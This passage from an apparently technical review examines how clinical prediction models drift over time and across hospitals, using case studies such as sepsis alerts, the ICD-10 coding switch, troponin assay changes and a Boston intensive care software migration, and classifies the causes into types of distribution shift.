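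The calibration curves for sepsis and delirium at Nürtingen moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, and the sepsis curve at Bad Oeynhausen shifted slightly. The kidney injury curves did not shift at either hospital, even when the researchers reduced the amount of kidney injury data and artificially lowered the incidence. They suspect the difference comes from the labels, because discharge codes defined sepsis and delirium while a rule based on laboratory values defined kidney injury. Coding policy can change abruptly, whereas a laboratory rule usually stays the same.

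At Nürtingen, the sepsis model flagged 119 of every 1,000 patients in 2018 and 172 in 2021, although about 17 per 1,000 had sepsis in each year. Even if the model caught every case, the share of correct alerts fell from 14% to 10%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think alerts probably rose because patient records came to contain more observations. The rise began before the pandemic, unlike the surge in Epic's sepsis alerts in spring 2020.

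They nevertheless found no significant change in net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones. That result depends heavily on the threshold. At the model's threshold of 2.67%, a false alert counts about 1/36 as much as a correct one. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients weigh as much as missing one and a half of the 17 sepsis cases, though the nurses who answer the alerts might weigh them differently.

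In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the VA's Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, they compared each December's scores from 2016 to 2020 with outcomes by the following March. The AUROC was stable, but the predicted risks were poorly calibrated among the highest-risk patients. Among the top 10% of scores, the PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by an estimated 18,288. The researchers found no significant drift before the pandemic.

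The PPV fell almost entirely because the outcome became rarer, from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. The tenth of veterans with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the outcomes in both the first and the last year, so the lower prevalence alone would reduce the PPV to 14.4%. Some veterans may also have been as ill as before but stayed away from hospital during the pandemic, in which case the score reflected their health accurately but overestimated their use of hospitals. Recalibration could not have restored the PPV, because the VA flags a fixed share of patients by rank.

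Random forests also drifted in the longest of the newer series. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained random forests on VA operations from 2013 to predict readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter up to 2023, on 1.57 million operations in total. Accuracy and calibration worsened for all three outcomes. The readmission model changed most, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Death and pneumonia rates stayed close to 1% and 2%, so a falling outcome rate is unlikely to explain the drift in those two models.

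### When the AUROC falls and every risk is right

The opposite pattern, in which discrimination falls while calibration holds, also occurs. Suppose that at one hospital half of the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, and a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Its AUROC is 0.74. At a second hospital, half of the patients have a 25% risk and half have a 35% risk, and the model is again exactly right. The average risk is 30% at both hospitals, but the AUROC at the second is only 0.56 because the patients' risks are closer together, which makes them harder to rank.

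This effect explains part of the drop in AUROC when the Tufts group tested cardiovascular models on clinical trial patients. A hospital or specialist ward with a narrow range of patients should therefore compare a model's AUROC with the highest AUROC achievable in its own patients. The model may not need changing even if its AUROC there is low.

### Prognosis, diagnosis and the direction of cause

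van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that the direction of cause determines which measure moves. He defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the way causes produce effects stays the same.

In prognosis, the inputs, such as age and cholesterol, usually come before the outcome and help cause it. A change in case mix then affects how common the inputs are but not the risk of a patient with given inputs. Under this covariate shift, a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated, but its AUROC changes as patients become more or less alike. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the symptoms and test results that serve as inputs. A change in case mix then makes the disease more or less common, while sick patients look the same as before. This prevalence shift changes calibration but not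 the AUROC.

He illustrates this with simulated patients in screening, general practice and hospital. With the parameters he chose, the best possible AUROC of the prognostic model is about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital, although the average risk is 33% in both general practice and hospital. The best possible AUROC of the diagnostic model is 0.76 in all three.

He also tested the idea on the Tufts registry, using 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As he had predicted, AUROCs varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but the comparison is weak because only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models.

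The table compares his argument with some of the models that researchers have followed over time or tested elsewhere.

| Model | Task | Expected if only case mix changed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA kidney injury, 2003–2012 | Prognosis | AUROC moves, calibration holds | AUROC held, calibration worsened |
| EuroSCORE, 2001–2011 | Prognosis | AUROC moves, calibration holds | AUROC held, calibration worsened |
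| Cardiovascular models in trials | Prognosis | AUROC moves, calibration holds | AUROC fell, predictions too extreme |
| Coronary disease model in Innsbruck | Diagnosis | Risks too low, since disease was more common | Risks too high |
| Ovarian tumour models | Diagnosis | AUROC holds | AUROC 0.90–0.95 at cancer centres, 0.85–0.93 elsewhere |

None of the five fits the argument. Its conclusions follow from the definitions, so the mismatches imply that something besides case mix changed each time. For EuroSCORE, the change was probably better surgery and aftercare. At cancer centres, malignant tumours may be more advanced and therefore easier to recognise, which would change how the disease appears in the model's inputs.

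The argument depends on two conditions that often fail in practice. First, the inputs must include enough of the causes of the outcome, or a change in an unrecorded cause will alter the risk of patients with the same inputs. Second, the model must be accurate for every type of patient. If a regression overestimates risk in the very old, its average calibration will worsen as the population ages, even if no individual's risk changes. Davis's thesis found this kind of drift in the models of death within 30 days, and the more flexible methods were less susceptible.

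Van Amsterdam's argument is most useful for interpreting a drop in performance. If a prognostic model's AUROC falls in a new setting, the patients there may simply be less varied. If its calibration worsens, the cause needs investigating, because a change in case mix alone should not do that to a good model. Van Amsterdam also points out that when neither measure changes, the two settings were most likely similar, so the test gives little reassurance about how the model would perform in a different setting.

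### What drift does to treatment decisions

If a model's predictions drift and a doctor keeps using the same threshold, the true risk at which the doctor acts changes. Suppose a urologist suggests a biopsy at a 10% predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer, and the share of men with the disease falls from 10% to 5%. By the prevalence correction, a prediction of 19% now corresponds to a true risk of 10%. Men with predictions between 10% and 19% would have biopsies even though their true risk is below the urologist's threshold.

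Underestimates can be more dangerous than overestimates. Emergency departments in Greater Manchester use a model called T-MACS to decide which patients with chest pain can go home. It classes anyone with an estimated risk below 2% as very low risk. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the model's formula in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* and expect the model to drift. A patient with none of its six warning signs and a troponin result of 8 has log-odds of −4.766 + 0.089 × 8 = −4.054, a risk of 1.7%. About 7% of the first patients assessed with T-MACS had a heart attack. If prevalence rose to 13% through a pure prevalence shift, the same patient's true risk would be about 3.4%, but the model would still class the patient as safe to discharge.

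Heart surgeons and hospitals use EuroSCORE to advise patients and to compare units, and Hickey and colleagues warn that poor calibration affects both uses. At the end of their series, a surgeon unwilling to operate at a predicted risk of 10% might have refused a patient whose actual risk was about 4%. A unit with average patients and a 5% death rate would have seemed to have a third fewer deaths than expected, even though its rate was nearly twice the national rate.

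The VA uses the Care Assessment Needs score to identify high-risk patients and reports what share of them receive a palliative care visit. That share hardly changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores. Among the flagged patients who had a visit, however, the share who neither died nor were hospitalized within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Staff who read only the reported share would not have noticed this rise.

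These errors need not change the AUROC, so a monitoring programme that tracks only AUROC would miss them. The AUROC can also stay steady when changes offset each other. In an example from van Amsterdam, one group of patients moves closer to zero risk, which raises the AUROC, while another moves towards 50%, which lowers it by the same amount. An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. In the VA surgical series, the gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes, and the gap between Black and White patients widened for pneumonia.

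A falling AUROC can be a sign that a model is helping patients. When staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcome, those patients count as false positives, so both the AUROC and the calibration appear to worsen. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. Recalibrating the model to these outcomes would lower the predicted risk of patients who stay well only because staff treat them.

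## Before-and-after studies of changes in coding, laboratory assays and record systems

Much of the drift in the long series reflected real changes, such as safer heart surgery. Records can also change while patients stay the same. Hospitals adopt new diagnosis codes, buy a different blood test or replace the software that stores heart rates, and a model trained on the old records then has to work with the new ones. These changes often happen on a single date, so researchers can compare the data just before and just after it.

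### The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10

American doctors and hospitals report diagnoses to insurers as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). On 1 October 2015 they switched from the ninth revision to the tenth, and the number of available codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Only 5% of the old codes correspond one-to-one to a new code. For many models, grouping software first sorts the codes into a few hundred clinical categories, such as "diabetes without complication", which serve as inputs or as the outcome.

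Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, measured how the US switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015 affected the recorded prevalence of diagnostic categories. They used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering about 22 million people under 65 in an average month. For each category, they fitted a line to the monthly share of people with such a diagnosis and allowed it to jump at the switch. In the grouping that the US health department uses to adjust payments to insurers, 20 of the 127 categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. So did 46 of the 282 categories in a grouping from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. None of the 19 broad chapters in the World Health Organization's grouping moved that much, which suggests that people's health and their use of care hardly changed.

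The table shows four of the health department's categories. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Category | People per 10,000 with the diagnosis, September 2015 | Jump at the switch | Change in people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.5 | +92% | +25.4 |
| Diabetes without complication | 116.8 | −19% | −22.3 |
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +132% | +1.16 |
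| Unstable angina and similar conditions | 2.85 | −32% | −0.90 |

The gain in one diabetes category nearly matches the loss in the other, and the two heart categories show the same pattern, so most of these patients probably moved from one category to its neighbour. Ellis and colleagues found the reasons by reviewing the codes. Under ICD-9, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar as separate codes, which the grouping would not necessarily count as a complication. ICD-10 has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which the grouping does count as one. Heart attacks jumped because the grouping software began in 2015 to place a common type (non-ST-elevation) in its heart attack category. AHRQ's grouping already did so, and its heart attack category barely changed.

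A coding change would immediately alter a fixed model's predictions. Suppose a logistic regression gives diabetes with chronic complications a weight of 0.7, which doubles the predicted odds of the outcome. A patient with diabetes and low blood sugar has a predicted risk of 8% in September. In October, the new coding puts the same patient in the chronic complications category, and the predicted risk becomes 15%. If the alert threshold is 10%, the patient now triggers an alert.

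The switch also changes recorded outcomes. If a model had predicted the health department's heart attack category perfectly in September, there would have been 2.3 recorded heart attacks in October for each one the model predicted. This change, called annotation shift, would look like a sudden failure of calibration.

Some studies suggest that models fitted to ICD-10 data predict about as well as separate models fitted to ICD-9 data. *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* reports c-statistics of 0.81 to 0.83 for models of death after a heart attack with either revision. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* reports c-statistics of 0.788 with ICD-10 and 0.784 with ICD-9. Neither paper tests whether a model fitted to ICD-9 data would still predict well on ICD-10 data. In the heart attack paper, the weight for sex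 changed direction, with men less likely than women to die in the ICD-9 model and more likely in the ICD-10 model.

### Troponin assays and the kidney-function equation

Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin, which emergency departments measure to find or rule out heart attacks. Laboratories can measure either troponin I or troponin T, and the numbers are not interchangeable. *Impact of switching high-sensitivity cardiac troponin assays on risk stratification* (2026) compares patients with suspected heart attacks before and after a change from troponin I to troponin T. The threshold for "low risk" was below 5 nanograms per litre with both tests. It classed 57.3% of the 13,146 patients tested for troponin I as low risk, but only 17.6% of the 12,703 tested for troponin T. If the two groups were alike, the change of test alone would move at least 39.7% of patients out of the low-risk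 category.

T-MACS, the chest pain model whose formula includes troponin, shows how a change of troponin test can alter a patient's estimated risk. Suppose a patient has none of the model's warning signs, and the same blood sample reads 4 on one test and 12 on the other. The estimated risk is 1.2% with the first reading and 2.4% with the second. The model's limit for very low risk is 2%, so the patient could go home in the first case but would stay for more tests in the second. The formula's weight for troponin is right for at most one of the two tests. If a hospital used a test that gives lower readings than the one the model was built on, the model would underestimate risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

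Doctors partly compensated for the change. After the switch, 3,775 patients went home after a single measurement, although only 2,241 were below the threshold, so at least 1,534 left for other reasons. An automatic alert with a fixed threshold can't adjust in this way.

A new assay also changes who is diagnosed with a heart attack, because the diagnosis depends on troponin. *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay* covers 12,489 patients in Swedish coronary care units, before and after the units adopted a more sensitive test with separate thresholds for men and women. Recorded heart attacks rose by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. In a trial at ten Scottish hospitals, *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* reports that 10,360 patients exceeded the new diagnostic threshold,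 1,771 of them only because the test was more sensitive, which raised the number of positive patients by about a fifth. After the hospitals adopted the test, 54% of these additional patients had another heart attack or died within five years, compared with 26% of all patients tested. A model trained on the old diagnosis would appear to underestimate risk when tested against the new one, although the new diagnosis is arguably better.

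A model's input can change even when the laboratory measurement does not. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine level, age and sex. The standard American equation of 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, and a new version in 2021 dropped race. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the old equation gives 63 if he is Black and 54 if he is not, while the new equation gives 58 for both. Doctors usually take a value below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so a model that uses this cut-off would raise the Black patient's predicted risk when the hospital switched equations. A model that uses the number itself would raise his predicted risk and lower the other man's. These errors could partly cancel in an overall calibration check, so a hospital would have to check each group separately.

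### A change of software in intensive care

Replacing the record system can affect every model input at once. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) uses data from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. In 2008 the hospital changed its intensive care software from CareVue to MetaVision. The two systems used different item numbers for the same measurement. Heart rate, for example, was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision.

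A model trained on CareVue data treats heart rate as missing for every MetaVision patient, because item 211, the CareVue code for heart rate, is empty. MetaVision records heart rate under a different number, which has no useful weight in the model because it never appeared in the training data. The same happens to blood pressure, blood tests and every other measurement whose number changed.

Researchers using the public database usually can't see this problem. Its publishers shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so most studies split patients into training and test sets at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained restricted access to the true years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive care stays, with 181 laboratory and bedside measurements, to predict death in intensive care. From 2003 onwards, they retrained each model every year on all earlier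 data and tested it on the following year's patients.

They then repeated the experiment with grouped inputs. Clinical experts merged the 181 items into 68 concepts, converted the values to common units and averaged them. The two heart rate items became one input, and so did the blood sugar measurements from finger pricks, serum and whole blood. The table gives each model's average AUROC over the test years and its largest fall from the first test year.

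| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D neural network | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping removed most of the loss for the random forest and nearly all of it for the logistic regression. For predicting a stay of more than three days, it cut the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03. Since grouping changes only how the inputs are organised, most of the loss came from changes in item numbers rather than in patients or care. The remaining falls could reflect real changes in care. They could also be due to chance, since the largest of several yearly differences will be above zero even for a stable model.

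Yearly retraining did not solve the problem with raw items. Most models recovered slowly after 2008 because old records dominated the training data. GRU-D, a network designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data. Automatic methods worked less well than the experts' grouping. Software that matched items by their written descriptions helped the logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. Using a standard statistical method to compress many inputs into fewer gave worse results than using the raw items.

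Splitting patients at random into training and test sets hides the effect of a software change. On raw items, Nestor and colleagues' random forest scored 0.82 when they ignored the dates and 0.76 when they tested it on later years. On grouped items, it scored 0.86 and 0.85. A random split puts patients from both software systems in the training set, so the model learns both item numbers for heart rate. A hospital about to change its software has no patients from the new system to train on.

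The experts' grouping applies only to this database, and another hospital would need its own even if it used the same data format. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* describes a kidney injury model and six sites with a common data format. Each site used a different set of codes for the same injectable antibiotic, vancomycin, and the model could use only the codes chosen by the training site.

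Recent studies describe other ways a migration damages data. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* (2026) concerns the field that records when a patient should return for the next colonoscopy. Such fields rarely transfer intact to a new system, and institutions often fill them with a generic interval, so a model that used the field would receive nearly the same value for everyone. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), a review of diagnostic errors, lists corrupted data and records matched to the wrong patient among the risks of changing vendors. *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic* (2026), a case study from Ontario, found that migration changes the whole workflow as well as the software, so staff may enter different information afterwards. Few studies have measured a model's accuracy both before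 and after a migration, and the Boston study remains the clearest.

### Research data and live data

The data can also differ between two copies of the same hospital's records. Developers usually train models on a research warehouse, a database that receives copies of the records after a delay and further processing. A model in use gets its data from the live system as it stands at that moment.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared a model's performance on live data and on data extracted later from the warehouse at the University of Michigan. The model estimates each inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017. They ran it on live data from July 2020 to June 2021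 without showing clinicians the scores. Later, they extracted the same patients' records for the same days from the warehouse and ran the model again.

This second run let them split the fall in performance into two parts:

total gap = (last year's warehouse data − this year's warehouse data) + (this year's warehouse data − this year's live data).

The AUROC fell by (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011. The first bracket compares two years with the same data source, so it measures the effect of time. The second compares two data sources for the same patients and days. The model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, despite the pandemic, but using live data lowered the AUROC by more than that gain.

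These differences are small, and the evidence for them is weak. Neither the total gap (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056) nor the part due to the live data was statistically significant, and only 188 of the 26,864 admissions in the live year involved the infection. The study demonstrates the method more convincingly than it shows that data feeds matter more than time.

Calibration gave the opposite result, with nearly all of the loss coming from the passage of time. Ötles and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years of warehouse data, and then only slightly more, to 0.189, with live data. The model's calibration was poor, although they call it fair. A model that gave every patient the true average risk of 0.6% would score about 0.006. Their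 model's predictions were therefore much too high to serve as probabilities, and the rise in the Brier score mostly means that they became higher still.

The live and warehouse versions of the inputs differed more than one would expect from the AUROCs. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find which inputs mattered, the researchers used data from the first half of the live year and replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing the inputs for patients' earlier medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, while replacing any other group raised it by at most 0.005.

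Some of these differences were errors that the hospital could fix, such as two data feeds that processed the same ward location in different ways. Others arise because the record keeps changing. Doctors cancel or change drug orders after placing them, and the flag that marks a test result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. The warehouse holds the later version, which did not exist when the model made its prediction. Ötles and colleagues therefore replaced drug orders with records of drugs that staff had given, which arrive later but change less.

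A statistical guarantee computed on warehouse data would miss this problem even if patients and treatments stayed the same. Hoeffding's bound would apply to future patients' records as they eventually appear in the warehouse, but the model needs to predict accurately from the records in the live system at the time it is used.

Other live tests have found small losses or none. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, ran a model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation. Its AUROC was 0.76 on past data and 0.77 live, even though a record system update renamed medications during the study and the laboratory added genes to the test. The most important inputs were age, earlier diagnoses and blood counts, which may be why renaming medications had little effect. The interval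 for the live AUROC, 0.66 to 0.87, is too wide to rule out a substantial loss. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a modest but significant fall in AUROC for a model of death after surgery. The live patients differed from the original ones, so the fall cannot be attributed to the data feed.

### What staff do is part of the data

Even a perfectly accurate health record reflects the hospital's practices as well as the patient's condition, because a blood test appears in it only if someone ordered it, at a particular time and for a reason. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well these circumstances predict survival. They used 272 common laboratory tests to predict which of the 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year would be alive three years later, adjusting for age, sex and race.

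For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of its result. In 118 (68%) of the 174 tests for which timing and results could be compared, the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test predicted survival better than the result did.

| Result | When staff did the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
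| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal result at 4 am have worse survival than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm because doctors rarely test healthy people in the middle of the night. Most early morning tests involve inpatients, which explains part of the difference, but the hour was still associated with survival after Agniel and colleagues allowed for that. Sicker patients also have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, among 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic, those with a severe illness that constantly threatens life (class 4 on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale)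 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1).

 

Using testing habits to predict risk is reasonable within one hospital, but the predictions can go wrong when those habits change. If a ward moves its routine blood tests from 4 am to 8 am, a model that treats early tests as a bad sign will lower its risk estimate for every patient on the ward. The kidney injury networks had the same weakness and lost accuracy when researchers shifted the time of day in the records.

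Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that such failures are normal. A disease has much the same causes and effects everywhere, but a model rarely has direct data on them. Its data are observations that depend on how each hospital measures, which tests it orders and when. A sufficiently powerful model can learn the significance of a test being done at a weekend or ordered by a certain doctor. They define a site as a place at a particular time, so the same hospital five years later is a different site. They trace the problem back to 1961, when the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease appeared and then failed on outside data.

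Lasko and colleagues expect that removing every input that reflects local habits would fail as a remedy, because nearly every entry in a record depends on those habits and little would remain. They don't consider it cheating to use such clues, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why. They propose two models. Each hospital trains the first for itself, to convert local observations into estimates of the patient's actual condition. The second uses those estimates to predict the disease and stays the same everywhere.

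Lasko and colleagues' best example comes from retinal scans. A system for deciding which patients to refer had an error rate of 5.5% on its original scanner and 46% on another type. The system had two stages, and the first marked the layers of tissue in the image. Retraining only that stage on the new scanner cut the error to 3%. This worked because the developers knew what the first stage should produce and could label examples of it. Nobody has such labels for ordinary hospital records, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation there. The experts' grouping in the Boston study does a small part of the first stage's job by hand. Lasko and colleagues also knew of no experiment that measured how much of the failure at new sites comes from local habits and how much from avoidable mistakes such as overfitting.

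### Announced and unannounced changes

Hospitals knew the date of the ICD-10 switch in advance, and 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes in the first month. But nobody could fully test the effect beforehand, because developers of the grouping software had to map the new codes before any clinician had used them in practice. AHRQ's revised grouping still largely followed the structure of ICD-9, so *Development and Assessment of a New Framework for Disease Surveillance* (2022) describes categories later built directly from ICD-10 codes.

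Laboratories can prepare better for a new assay because they can run both tests on the same blood. *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* describes a Scottish trial in which each hospital did this for 6 to 12 months, while doctors saw and acted on only the old test's results. Before switching, a hospital could use paired results like these to calculate how many patients would cross a model's threshold with the new assay, and adjust the test's weight in the model or the threshold.

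Other changes came without warning to the people who relied on the data. In 2004, four years before the Boston hospital changed its software, staff suddenly began recording one measure of blood pressure much more often. At Michigan, the feed that reports admissions and transfers lagged from mid-December 2020 to February 2021, and the model failed to run on 10 of 356 days. For 46 patients, the live and warehouse scores differed by more than half the scale. For 41 of them, the model had missed many days of the stay, nearly always more than a week.

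## Studies that assign failures to a type of distribution shift

Most losses in performance can't be traced to a known change, such as a new record system or troponin test, so researchers have to work out the cause afterwards. The cause determines the repair. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there, so they try reweighting. It hardly helps, because the two hospitals use monitors that produce different readings for the same patient, and the readings need to be converted.

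### Two ways to write the same distribution

Let X stand for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

P(X) is how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome for patients with those inputs. P(Y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. The usual types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

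| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X) | P(Y given X) | The hospital admits older patients, but the risk at each age is the same |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | The disease becomes more common, but its symptoms are the same |
| Concept | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the pure case | A new drug lowers the risk of death for patients with the same inputs |
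| Annotation | P(Y given X), because the outcome has a new definition | The patients' actual condition | A laboratory lowers the threshold for diagnosing a heart attack |

These types are not exclusive, because a change in P(Y) or P(X | Y) usually changes both P(X) and P(Y | X). In the earlier blood marker example, a pure prevalence shift from 10% to 30% raises the share of patients who test positive from 17% to 31%, and the probability that a patient with a positive marker is ill from 47% to 77%. A researcher who looked only at P(X) and P(Y | X) would record both a covariate shift and a concept shift.

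The term "label shift" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In machine learning it usually means prevalence shift, as in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), but others use it for annotation shift, a change in the labels themselves. Mixing up the two can lead to the wrong correction. For example, after the switch to ICD-10, most of the extra heart attacks recorded in one grouping were of a type that the software had just begun to count, but a prevalence correction would still raise every patient's predicted risk.

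*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* uses "concept shift" broadly, to cover new diagnostic criteria and outcome definitions as well as real changes in how features relate to outcomes. A model's error rate looks the same either way, but a new definition calls for new labels, while a real change in risk may call only for recalibration.

### Castro, Walker and Glocker's scheme for medical images

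Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a variable Z to this framework for the patient's actual anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image X is an imperfect measurement of it. They also add the direction of causation between the image and the label.

To find the causal direction, they suggest imagining that someone edits the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label, as when a radiologist outlines a tumour by eye. A biopsy result would not change, because the disease causes both the result and the image's appearance. The same photograph of a mole can belong to either kind of task, depending on whether the label is a dermatologist's impression or a biopsy result.

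| Shift | Direction | What differs between sites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Image causes label | Anatomy, P(Z) | Age, sex, diet, ethnicity |
| Annotation | Image causes label | Labelling, P(Y given X) | Grading policy, experience of the annotators |
| Prevalence | Disease causes image | P(Y) | Balance of cases and controls |
| Manifestation | Disease causes image | P(Z given Y) | How the disease appears in the body |
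| Acquisition | Either | P(X given Z) | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |

Acquisition shift is a change in the image of the same anatomy. *RadEdit* (2023) counts patient positioning and image markings as acquisition shift, so the category covers the metal tokens on chest X-rays and the position of a patient's shoulders. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, classes both scanner differences and changes in the patient population as covariate shift. That is misleading if the reader assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same when the scanner changes. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look slightly cloudy, a slightly cloudy image implies a lower chance of disease than it did on the old scanner.

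The types also differ in how hard they are to correct. Castro and colleagues note that a predictor remains valid under a pure population shift if the model is flexible enough and the training data cover the new patients. Developers can correct for prevalence shift if they know the new prevalence. Annotation shift may require relabeling some of the data, and developers cannot correct for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about what changed.

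It is often unclear which row of the table applies. Many chest X-ray labels come from radiology reports, and Castro and colleagues note that a radiologist's conclusion may rest on blood tests as well as the image. The model's outputs may not show which type of shift occurred either. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in image characteristics can alter the distribution of a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. A hospital that saw more high scores after installing a new scanner might therefore recalibrate for a rise in disease that had not happened.

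### Verdicts on the main cases

The studies of the main cases did not calculate how much of each performance loss came from each type of shift. The attributions below are inferred from the studies' experiments and what the researchers knew about the hospitals.

| Case | Verdict | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays at three hospital systems | Acquisition differences combined with unequal prevalence | A network identified the hospital almost perfectly, and the gap between internal and external scores closed when prevalence was equal | High that this inflated the internal score, low that it explains the losses between single hospitals |
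| The same X-rays | Annotation shift | Each site produced its labels in a different way | High that it occurred, but its effect is unknown |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Annotation shift | Epic and the auditors defined sepsis and its onset differently | Moderate, because accounts of Epic's label disagree |
| The same model | Change in case mix | AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 within one hospital network | Moderate |
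| The same model | No shift, since the loss depends on which scores count | AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.62 on the same hospitalisations with different cut-off times | High |
| COVID-19 models from small early samples | Mostly overfitting and biased sampling | The Hu model had a calibration slope near 0.3 in London and on average elsewhere | Moderate |
| 4C Mortality Score in Switzerland | Covariate shift plus concept shift | Lower scores account for a fall in deaths from 32% to 20%, but 10% died | High for the first, moderate for the second |
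| Kidney injury in VA hospitals | Concept shift, which lowered the prevalence | Incidence fell although patients became older and had more illnesses | Moderate |
| New intensive care software in Boston | Acquisition shift | Grouping equivalent items cut the logistic regression's largest loss of AUROC from 0.13 to 0.01 | High |
| Switch to ICD-10 | Acquisition shift for inputs, annotation shift for outcomes | Neighbouring categories jumped in opposite directions in the same month | High |

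The conclusions are most certain where researchers could undo the change or keep the patients the same. Nestor and colleagues reversed the software change by merging the item numbers, and Kamran and colleagues varied the cut-off time on one set of hospitalisations. The conclusions of the Swiss and VA studies are less certain because they rely on ruling out other explanations.

Most of the cases mix types of shift, and Butler and colleagues say that mixtures are more common than not in health care. Even a careful description of two sites may not be enough to separate the types. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) classifies a move from Stanford's chest X-rays to the NIH collection as a change in both technology and population, and states that other factors are unknown.

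### Why the split depends on the order

Even complete data from both hospitals would not always give a single way to assign a failure to types of shift. Suppose a model's error at the old hospital is 12% for inpatients and 2% for outpatients, and 30% of patients there are inpatients. At the new hospital, the error is 15% for inpatients and 3% for outpatients, and 60% of patients are inpatients. The table gives the overall error for each combination of error rates and patient mix.

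| | 30% inpatients | 60% inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Old error rates (12% and 2%) | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| New error rates (15% and 3%) | 6.6% | 10.2% |

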